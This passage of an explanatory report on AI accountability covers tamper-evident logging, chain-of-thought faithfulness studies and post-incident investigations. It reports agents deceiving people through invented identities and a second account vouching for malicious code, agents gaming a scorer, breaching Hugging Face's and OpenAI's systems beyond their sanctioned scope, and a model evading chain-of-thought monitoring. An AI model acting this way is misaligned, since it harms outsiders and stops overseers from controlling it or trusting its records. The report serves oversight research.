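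A chain is also slow to check when an investigator wants only one entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that proving a randomly chosen entry belongs to a log of 80 million would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. They arranged the log as a tree instead. With four entries, the program hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs (1 with 2, and 3 with 4), then hashes those two results together to get the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the hospital supplies entry 2, the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The checker recomputes the root and compares it with the deposited one. Doubling the log adds only one level to the tree, so a proof for the 80-million-entry log took about 3 KB.

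Crosby and Wallach assume that the keeper of the log may be dishonest. Their tree-structured log lets auditors demand proof that today's log still contains yesterday's entries unchanged. This protection works only if auditors ask for the proof, because a keeper who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers without being detected.

### Recording at the point of action

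The designs of 2026 place the recorder between the model's decision and the tool that carries it out. Nian and colleagues report tests of one such program, Aegis, which they built. When an agent tries to use a tool, Aegis scans the details of the call, compares them with the operator's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the decision in a signed hash chain.

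Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It typically delayed a call by 8.3 milliseconds, and by more than 23 milliseconds in only 1% of cases. These delays are hardly noticeable when the model takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis recorded which agent made the call, but not the full chain of agents and people who had passed the task along. In Ms Ward's case, it might show that the mail agent sent the results, but not which agent had supplied the address.

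In the same paper, Nian and colleagues argue that most agents are not ready for an audit, based on a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects. Their scanner reported 617 security problems, 64% of which involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. This evidence is indirect, because a program with a security hole may still keep good records, and only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence category. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on their own tools throughout, looked only at open-source projects, and never carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

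Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much time the record-keeping alone takes. Their recorder builds a hash chain, groups every 100 entries into a tree, links each tree's root to the previous one and deposits the result on a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite it. Writing an entry typically took 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary log. They describe the 48 microseconds as added time, but a company that already keeps logs would add only about 27. One entry in 100 took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to prepare a deposit.

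Each entry took up 512 bytes, so 100,000 entries would take up about 51 MB, plus any documents and emails the operator keeps with them. Depositing a hash after every 100 entries would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At one entry a second, at most about 100 seconds of the log would lack outside protection. Depositing a hash after every ten entries would cut this to ten seconds and cost $23 per 100,000 entries on the cheap blockchain.

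These timings come mostly from artificial workloads. The team also replayed records of a real coding agent, but those records contained only 38 events. The team did not compare the blockchain with cheaper places to deposit a hash, such as a timestamping service. Bindschaedler and colleagues say such a service may be the better choice when the parties have agreed beforehand to trust it.

### Testing the seals

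To test the seals, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten places.

| Type of tampering | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | With outside deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

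The chain missed only changes to the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. The team evidently altered entries without recomputing the later hashes, so the 90% does not measure how well a chain resists a forger who controls the whole log. Such a forger would recompute the hashes, and only the outside deposit would expose the change. The last row is the most relevant to a dispute with an operator, because a company that keeps two internally consistent logs could show one to its regulator and the other to a court.

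The same experiments showed that structured entries make a log easier to search. The team planted a prompt injection in a simulated run and looked for the safety check that had evaluated the harmful command. A text search of the ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the correct entry. The team had designed both the incident and the searches, so an investigator who doesn't know what to look for would probably do worse.

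### Who approved the agent

Some of the evidence dates from long before the run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live, who approved it and for which customers, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. At many companies, this information is scattered across emails, configuration files and experiment records.

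Ojewale and colleagues therefore put human decisions in the same hash chain as technical events. Their free software library can log the start of training, test results and changes to a live system. Managers use a separate command to record an approval, an exception to the usual controls or a formal statement, such as one about a dataset's licence. Each entry of this kind records the person responsible, their reasons and any conditions. If the hospital had approved its correspondence agent only for internal mail, these entries would show whether anyone had approved a later extension of its use.

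Ojewale and colleagues describe the library as a demonstration and report no experiments. They expect the overhead to be modest but don't measure it, and they leave open whether auditors would find the records useful. The library's hash chain has no secret key, and nothing from it is stored with an outside party, so anyone who can edit the file could rewrite it or cut off its end, and the checking program would accept the result. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures and outside timestamps for operators who need more protection.

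Nian and colleagues point out that this library records a model's lifecycle, from training to monitoring, but not an agent's individual tool calls and retries. An operator would need both kinds of record, with matching version numbers, to connect a harmful act to the person who approved the agent.

### When the log is missing

Nian and colleagues also tested a method for cases where only the final text survives. Each agent slightly favours certain words in a secret pattern, and an auditor who knows the patterns can work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly.

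In another test, the team removed every agent identifier, and the score for naming the agents fell to between 21% and 24%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The comparison methods scored only 0% to 4%, so the test may be harder than a simple guess, but these figures are a weak basis for blaming a particular agent. The method also can't recover deleted tool calls or show whether anyone broke a rule, and the team did not test it against someone trying to destroy the pattern.

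### False entries and missing ones

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones, so if the agent writes "nurse approved by phone" when no nurse did, the chain will preserve that entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that each approval carry the approver's digital signature for that specific action. The hospital could then prove that the nurse's key was used to approve the email, although somebody else might have used her computer.

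As with the delivery robot, an intact chain doesn't show that the log is complete. The agent could, for example, send an email through a channel that isn't logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system doesn't guarantee completeness. It can detect that a whole batch of 100 entries is missing, but not that the recorder left one action out of a batch.

An agent that can run commands on a computer can often edit the files there, including its own log, which is the main reason to put the recorder outside the agent's reach. Altered transcripts came up in the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The recorder should run on a separate machine that the agent can't access. The agent also shouldn't have the passwords for the tools it uses. If only the recorder's gateway can log in to the mail server, the agent can't send an email without going through the gateway,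 unless it finds a security flaw or another account.

The hospital can then compare the gateway's log with the mail server's log. If the server sent 41 messages for the agent and the gateway recorded 40, one is missing from the gateway's log. A log that the agent writes about itself can't provide this check, however carefully the hospital seals it.

If the gateway fails, the agent has to either stop or carry on without a record. Stopping is the safer choice for an agent that sends letters, but perhaps not for one that controls a drug pump. Separating the recorder from the agent also doesn't prevent the operator from switching it off or routing some calls around it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that a chip could attest that the gateway is running the approved software, but they haven't built this.

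### Privacy and deletion

A log detailed enough to explain the email to Ms Ward's employer also contains her test results, creating a second copy that someone could steal or misuse. It also records when each nurse approved something and how long the nurse took. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs shouldn't become an excuse for monitoring staff, and propose logging every access to the log itself.

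They recommend storing descriptions and hashes instead of full text where possible. A hash can confirm that another copy of the text is genuine, but if the hospital keeps only the hash of the email and the employer deletes its copy, nobody can find out what the email contained. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs conflict with the legal principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary, and don't claim to have resolved the conflict.

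Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's contents with a different key and put only hashes in the chain. An investigator who needs three entries out of 1,000 gets three keys and can't read the rest. To delete an entry's contents, the operator destroys the key and leaves the hash in place, so the chain remains valid. But the recorder derives the keys for all the entries in a batch from one batch key, so destroying a single entry's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists. By the paper's formula, the recorder can also recompute the batch key from a master secret, so the operator would have to destroy that too. The team doesn't claim that this kind of deletion satisfies European privacy law.

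Crosby and Wallach's tree provides another way to delete old entries. The program marks certain entries as important when it stores them, and marks every branch that contains one. The hospital can later delete the unmarked branches, keep their hashes and prove that it deleted no marked entries. But it has to choose what to mark in advance, so if Ms Ward complains a year later, an entry that looked routine at the time may already be gone. The law sets a minimum period for keeping some logs, but an operator still can't know which routine entries will matter later.

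### Blocking the act instead

Ms Ward would rather the email had never gone out than have a perfect record of it. People who think prevention matters more than auditing can argue that a log doesn't undo a payment, restore a deleted database or make an employer forget a diagnosis. On this view, an operator with a limited budget should spend it on blocking harmful acts, and use detailed logs only where they help improve the blocking.

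Nian and colleagues reply that blocking doesn't remove the need for a record, because someone still has to explain why the system blocked one act and allowed another, and who overrode it. Their strongest point is that Aegis blocks and records at the same gateway, and the two together take 8.3 milliseconds. An operator who already uses the blocking therefore gets most of the log with little extra overhead.

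Their own results also suggest that blocking can't be the only safeguard. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, which they weren't, blocking all of them would still be compatible with about 6% of attacks getting through. At the measured false-alarm rate, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would have about 12 of them stopped, and staff who have to release these every day may start approving calls without looking.

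Whether the hospital should spend more on the gateway or the log depends on the rule. A gateway can detect an email to an unverified address before it is sent, and the harm from sending it is hard to reverse, so the hospital should block it. For a rule against discrimination, the hospital needs the log, because a gateway that checks one call at a time can't detect discrimination across many decisions.

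## Do a model's stated reasons count as evidence?

Neither a gateway nor a log of tool calls can show whether a system kept a rule about motives, such as "never deceive". The most obvious evidence of motive is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers or acts. If the delivery robot wrongly told a patient that her medicine was on its way, and its chain of thought reads, "The pharmacy sent it ten minutes ago," the hospital will want to present this as proof of an honest mistake.

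The proof works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the stated reason actually produced the output. The robots with verified ethical rules met this condition because their program logged the rule it had just applied. A language model generates both its reasoning and its answer one token at a time, and nothing in that process forces the two to match. Many researchers treat the reasoning as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 17 of 27 recent autonomous-systems papers using chains of thought also regarded them as a way to interpret the model.

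### Planting a reason

To check faithfulness, experimenters need cases in which they already know the real reason. Researchers at Anthropic created such cases in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the method and applies it to more models:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, say with C.
2. The experimenters ask again and add a hint, such as that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A.
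3. If the model now answers A, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In Anthropic's experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is candid. When further training made the models rely on hints more often, they still disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

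When disclosure rates are this low, a chain of thought that mentions no deceptive motive is only weak evidence that the robot was honest. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the robot made an honest mistake and that it lied to stop the patient asking. If a lying robot revealed that motive 25% of the time and an honest one never wrote of it, finding no such motive in the chain of thought would lower the probability of a lie only from 50% to 43%. If a lying robot revealed it 90% of the time, the probability would fall to 9%. Nobody has measured the rate for hospital robots, so the investigator wouldn't know which figure to use. A line such as "she'll stop asking if I say it's coming" would be much stronger evidence, because an honest robot would seldom write it. As with the consent rule, it is easier to show from the record that a robot broke a rule against deception than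 that it followed the rule.

Young tested 12 models with public weights and found disclosure rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its score in Anthropic's experiment. Young suggests several possible explanations, including more explicit hints, an update to the model by its provider, and a judge that accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. An expert witness therefore can't treat a published disclosure rate as a fixed property of a model.

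The rate also depends on the method used to assess the text. Young assessed the same 10,276 chains of thought in two ways, once with Claude Sonnet 4 and once with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models for unclear cases.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
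| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counted any mention of the professor's belief, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model might mention the professor, present its work as independent and still give his answer. Two experts reading the robot's transcript could disagree in the same way about whether the robot had disclosed its reason.

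Operators also need to keep the chain of thought, because a log of only the final answers would lose most of the acknowledgements. A rougher keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions too. One sign is that a model gives the same answer when asked whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A, and supports it with a different argument each time.

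### Is the reasoning false or just incomplete?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint experiments confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model does a vast number of calculations in parallel, and no short text could list every influence on them. In the paper's hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought counted as unfaithful. But when Zaman and Srivastava erased individual reasoning steps from the models' learned knowledge, they found that many of these chains contained at least one step that affected the answer.

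They also sampled many chains of thought per question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it reached almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. This supports their view that the model can disclose the hint but often happens not to. The result is little help to an investigator, who has the transcript of only one run. If each run independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 runs would be almost 90%.

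The distinction is also less useful for applying rules about motives than for research. The robot's reasoning could be accurate in everything it includes and still omit the aim of stopping the patient from asking, which is the only part the rule is about.

### Reasoning that a model can't do silently

A model can copy a professor's answer without writing out any reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested what happens when a model needs written reasoning to use a clue. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, chose maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, and added clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an email exchange that gave the answer as 4 more than the solution to a riddle. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model might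 have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

METR used a more relaxed standard than Anthropic. A chain of thought could pass by showing the steps from the clue to the answer, even if the model claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. That standard is enough to detect odd behavior, but in a dispute about motives, the model's false account of where it got the numbers would be the main issue.

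METR also asked a second model to judge from the chain of thought alone whether the first had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that didn't. If one run in 100 used a clue, only about a fifth of the flagged runs would be real cases. This detector is useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but a flag by itself would be poor evidence against a particular system.

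A 2026 replication by Dhoot tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With simple hints, the models gave the hinted answer without disclosing the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they gave the same answer with no hint. With hints that had to be calculated, the difference was at most 5 points. Dhoot notes that the models might have been unable to decode the harder hints or less inclined to follow them, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Most of the models had to write out their working to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 didn't, so an investigator would have to measure what the model in question can do without writing out its reasoning.

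These results suggest that written reasoning is better evidence about an elaborate scheme than about a single lie. The robot's false statement about the medicine takes one sentence and no planning, and models are most likely to leave out their reasons in easy cases like this.

### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

The evidence may also get weaker as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model has lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers are less able to detect misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed model card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

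OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI says these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It also says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

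The last claim partly depends on how OpenAI measured it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flagging relied on the chain of thought, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it wrote less that a monitor would flag. For the same reason, after an incident, a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is weaker evidence of innocence if it comes from Astra than if it comes from Sol.

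Astra also uses looped transformers, a design that can run the same network layers several times before producing the next token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. If that happened, the argument that models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks would no longer hold.

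### Evidence from inside the model

OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. One is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the words the model would be most likely to write if it had to produce its output from that layer. In chains of thought that never mentioned the professor, they found places where words from the hint were among the five most likely words.

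Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis to separate a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Roughly, an experimenter takes the chain of thought that the model wrote with the hint, removes the hint from the question and checks whether the answer still shifts. If it does, part of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. They found that this can happen even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. In such cases the chain of thought contributes to the answer, but a reader can't tell from it that the hint played a part.

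If tests like these showed that "out of stock" was prominent in the robot's activations when it told the patient that her medicine was coming, the hospital would find it harder to argue that the robot lacked the information. But a word's presence in the activations doesn't show that it influenced the statement. Zaman and Srivastava call the logit lens a coarse view, and their models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models of 2026.

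Knowledge that no single word expresses is harder to find. To test whether a model believed a person was real, researchers could train a probe, a simple classifier that distinguishes activations from different situations. They would need training examples in which they knew what the model believed, which is what is in dispute. A positive result would show that the activations resembled those examples. An investigator also needs the model's weights and the complete text of the run to recompute the activations, so a summary of the reasoning wouldn't be enough.

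### Explanations computed afterwards

For models that write no reasoning, such as most credit models, companies can compute an explanation after the decision. Some methods score how much each input contributed to the decision. Others look for a change that would have reversed it, as in "you would have got the loan if you had earned £5,000 more".

Even a decision made by a simple rule can have several correct explanations. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a low income or has missed a payment, and an applicant has done both. If an analyst removes one fact at a time, the applicant is still refused, so neither fact seems to matter. If the analyst starts with an applicant who has neither problem and adds one fact, either is enough for a refusal, so each seems fully responsible. SHAP, a widely used method, averages each fact's effect over the orders in which the facts could be added and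 gives each half the responsibility.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the freedom to choose among post-hoc explanations makes them unsuitable when the parties' interests conflict. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank facing a complaint has an incentive to choose the one that is hardest to contest, and nobody can prove that another was more correct. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to the same decision by the same model and got markedly different answers. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different changes to each person's data that would reverse the decision of a common type of model.

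The bank can also influence the explanation by choosing the model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP explained one of the shared predictions differently for each model. This discretion makes it easier to deliberately fairwash a credit model. Bordt and colleagues recommend testing the decisions directly, as New York's regulator did with Goldman's, and using inherently interpretable models where society won't allow the operator any discretion.

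*ExpProof* (2025) responds to Bordt and colleagues with zero-knowledge proofs. A company that has committed to its model could prove that an explanation came from that model, so it couldn't swap in another model when somebody complains. A regulator could also prescribe the explanation method and its settings in advance, so the company couldn't choose among explanations. Both measures make explanations harder to manipulate, but the prescribed method would still give only one of several reasonable explanations, and a company could still train a model to produce convenient ones.

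A chatbot's own answer, when somebody asks it afterwards why it did something, is also an explanation generated after the event.

### The agent with two accounts

In July 2026 investigators had to work out from a transcript what an agent had known. *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI gave agents on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

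In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent apparently mistook a public software project for part of the challenge and proposed a malicious change to its code. It invented identities to win the maintainer's approval. When another user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

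Willison (2026) reproduces part of AISI's technical report, including a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to delay a supportive comment from its second account so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The second account then vouched for the code, and the first thanked it for its independent verification. This is strong evidence that the agent set out to create a false impression, because the plan in its private reasoning matches its public posts, which are a separate record. The effort also lasted more than a day, and the experiments with difficult clues suggest that a model is likely to write down planning on that scale.

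The agent's reasoning is much weaker evidence of what it knew about the developers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it apparently still took the developers for characters in the test. AISI describes its findings so far as mixed and can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. METR is due to carry out an independent review.

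Whether the agent broke its rules therefore depends on their wording. It broke them if they prohibit creating false impressions, whoever the maintainer was. If they prohibit only knowingly deceiving real people, nobody can yet show whether it broke them.

### How courts infer intent

Courts can't read people's thoughts either, so they infer intent from conduct. In England, the Criminal Justice Act 1967 requires a court to consider all the evidence when deciding what a defendant intended or foresaw. The court doesn't have to infer intent merely because the result was a natural and probable consequence of the defendant's actions. Preparation, false names and lies told afterwards count against a defendant. A person who had done what the agent did would struggle to deny an intention to deceive, and a prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that the person knew GitHub users were human.

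Inferences from a cover-up are less reliable for an agent than for a person. When a person covers something up, it often suggests that they knew they had done wrong and feared the consequences. The agent's cover-up would have helped it complete its task whether the maintainer was real or simulated, so it doesn't show which the agent believed. AISI explains the deception as a by-product of pursuing a hard task, which a faulty prompt had made look impossible in some runs.

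Recklessness may be a better comparison than knowledge. In many legal systems, a person is reckless if they are aware of a serious risk and unreasonably take it. The agent's reasoning included the possibility that its surroundings were real, and the agent carried on. That comes close to what a court would look for in a person, although the law doesn't treat an agent as a defendant.

A court would be more likely to examine the people in charge. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that the agent's awareness could affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but would not by itself settle any legal question of intent. AISI's own account is more useful here. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, and it admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved.

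Investigators can repeat the event with an agent, which courts can't do with a defendant. They could restart the agent from the same point, tell it that the maintainer is a real person and see whether it stops. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If that were the true rate and the runs were independent, 13 reruns without an unsanctioned action would be enough to suggest, at the 95% level, that the warning made a difference. But the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The reruns would also show how the agent tends to behave when told the maintainer is real, rather than what it believed in July, and it might recognise them as a test.

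An operator can avoid much of the difficulty by writing a rule about what the agent does instead of what it knows, such as "treat everyone you contact as real unless your instructions name them as simulated". An investigator could check whether the agent followed that rule by comparing its instructions with the messages it sent, without establishing what it believed. But the operator would have to list every simulated person in advance, which gives the agent information that a realistic test is often designed to withhold.

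## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face: an investigation from the record

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that somebody had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents. Two reports published on 26 August reconstruct the attack from the agents' messages and transcripts. OpenAI wrote one. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

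### From a test to an attack

In early July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to extract a secret string, called a flag, from a practice target. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified flaw is useless against 30% to 40% of the targets, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. They discovered that they could leave notes for one another on a server that supplied them with software packages, and about 1,200 of them did so between 8 and 13 July. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

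The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the targets, which would have been enough for a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them therefore tried to fool this check, which OpenAI wasn't running. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scorer.

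The agents used credentials left exposed on the internet and flaws they found in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The signals OpenAI missed

OpenAI describes several warnings before the attack and one after it.

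| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet | No response described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the internal network | On-call staff linked this to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the package server, and staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, replaced it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
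| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

The alert of 27 June was the best opportunity to prevent the attack. The on-call staff had identified both the test and the message board two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. Stopping would also have been safe, because nobody depended on ExploitGym and only OpenAI's research would have been delayed.

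OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The staff who handled the June alert did know about it, so the problem was partly communication, as it was at Cruise. But OpenAI doesn't explain why those staff thought the run could continue. Without a record of what they knew and whom they told, an outsider can't judge whether their advice was reasonable at the time. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

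OpenAI also says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI was testing its own fix, as Uber did with its simulation after the Tempe crash.

### How two investigations became one

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet suspect its own agents.

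By the time of the alert on 19 July, which had no apparent connection with Hugging Face, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Between the alert and the order to stop the runs, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they interfered with the tool, but an intruder with such credentials may be able to affect the evidence as well as the systems.

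The next day OpenAI's staff examined files that the agents had stored in somebody else's account on an outside service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so the staff contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to a break-in on its own systems. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account.

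This match is stronger evidence than either company's logs alone, because each company collected its evidence before it knew about the other's. The match came a week after the attack ended. The alert that led to the match was about OpenAI's own systems, so if the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the attack only when Hugging Face traced the server address.

Anthropic disclosed similar breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first public statement. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. The earliest breach was in April, so the public learned of it three to four months later.

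### Rebuilding and preserving

After a break-in, a company has good reason to wipe the affected machines quickly, since the intruder may have left a hidden way back in. But wiping a machine destroys any evidence that exists only there. OpenAI faced this conflict twice.

On 5 July OpenAI took the package server offline and preserved its storage, and the next day it started a new, empty server. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the switch had erased all messages from the earlier board. The preserved storage may still contain them, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch and no board activity from 26 June to 6 July. They had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from that period.

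Preserving evidence proved useful on 20 July. OpenAI had arranged to preserve the files in the outside account as well as remove them from public view, and those files contained the credentials that linked the two investigations. If staff had deleted the files, they would have lost that link. OpenAI also copied the message board's contents that day. Its responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

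OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the systems around them. Its report doesn't say whether anyone copied the disks first. The disks could have helped show whether the agents had edited the message board. By 19 July the agents had administrator control of the machines that hosted the board, and OpenAI didn't copy it until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to delete or edit messages, but saw none succeed and think it unlikely that the agents materially altered the board.

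The research model was also evidence. Investigators might have restarted it from a chosen point to see what changed its behaviour, as in the case of the agent with two accounts. But OpenAI had deactivated the model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers, including its own, so Wijk and colleagues could study only what it had already done. These steps were a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked two companies' systems, and they keep it available for a later investigation.

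### A record without times

The investigators worked mainly from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The board's 1.2 million entries contained more than 70,000 messages and files, many split into pieces. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, and most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens.

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but the individual actions had no timestamps. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. Without timestamps, the investigators couldn't tell which agent had made a discovery first or who had copied whom. They estimated the missing times by finding places where an agent happened to learn the time, for example from a web server's reply, and spacing the entries in between evenly. If an agent saw that it was 10:00 and later that it was 10:20, with nine entries in between,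 this method would put the entries two minutes apart.

To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covers stretches where estimating is easy. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The method also placed one falsified transcript entry before the message board existed, which the investigators think is a mistake.

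Another check is to compare their times with the ones that OpenAI gives for the same events.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 09:41 |
| An agent first extracts data from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 16:07 |

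The two reports agree well, but they aren't fully independent, because OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation. An error of 12 seconds hardly matters for an attack that lasted several days, though it would make the log of a car crash useless.

The reports give different start times for the board, but both are probably right and differ only on whether a test entry counts as a message. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01 on 8 July, whereas Wijk and colleagues say that an agent set up the main board at about 23:00. They also say that this agent had discovered seven hours earlier that it could leave entries on the server, and had made only test entries until then.

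### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators could test whether the transcripts were complete by checking them against the message board. An agent had to take some action to post a message, so a complete set of transcripts should contain that action for every message on the board.

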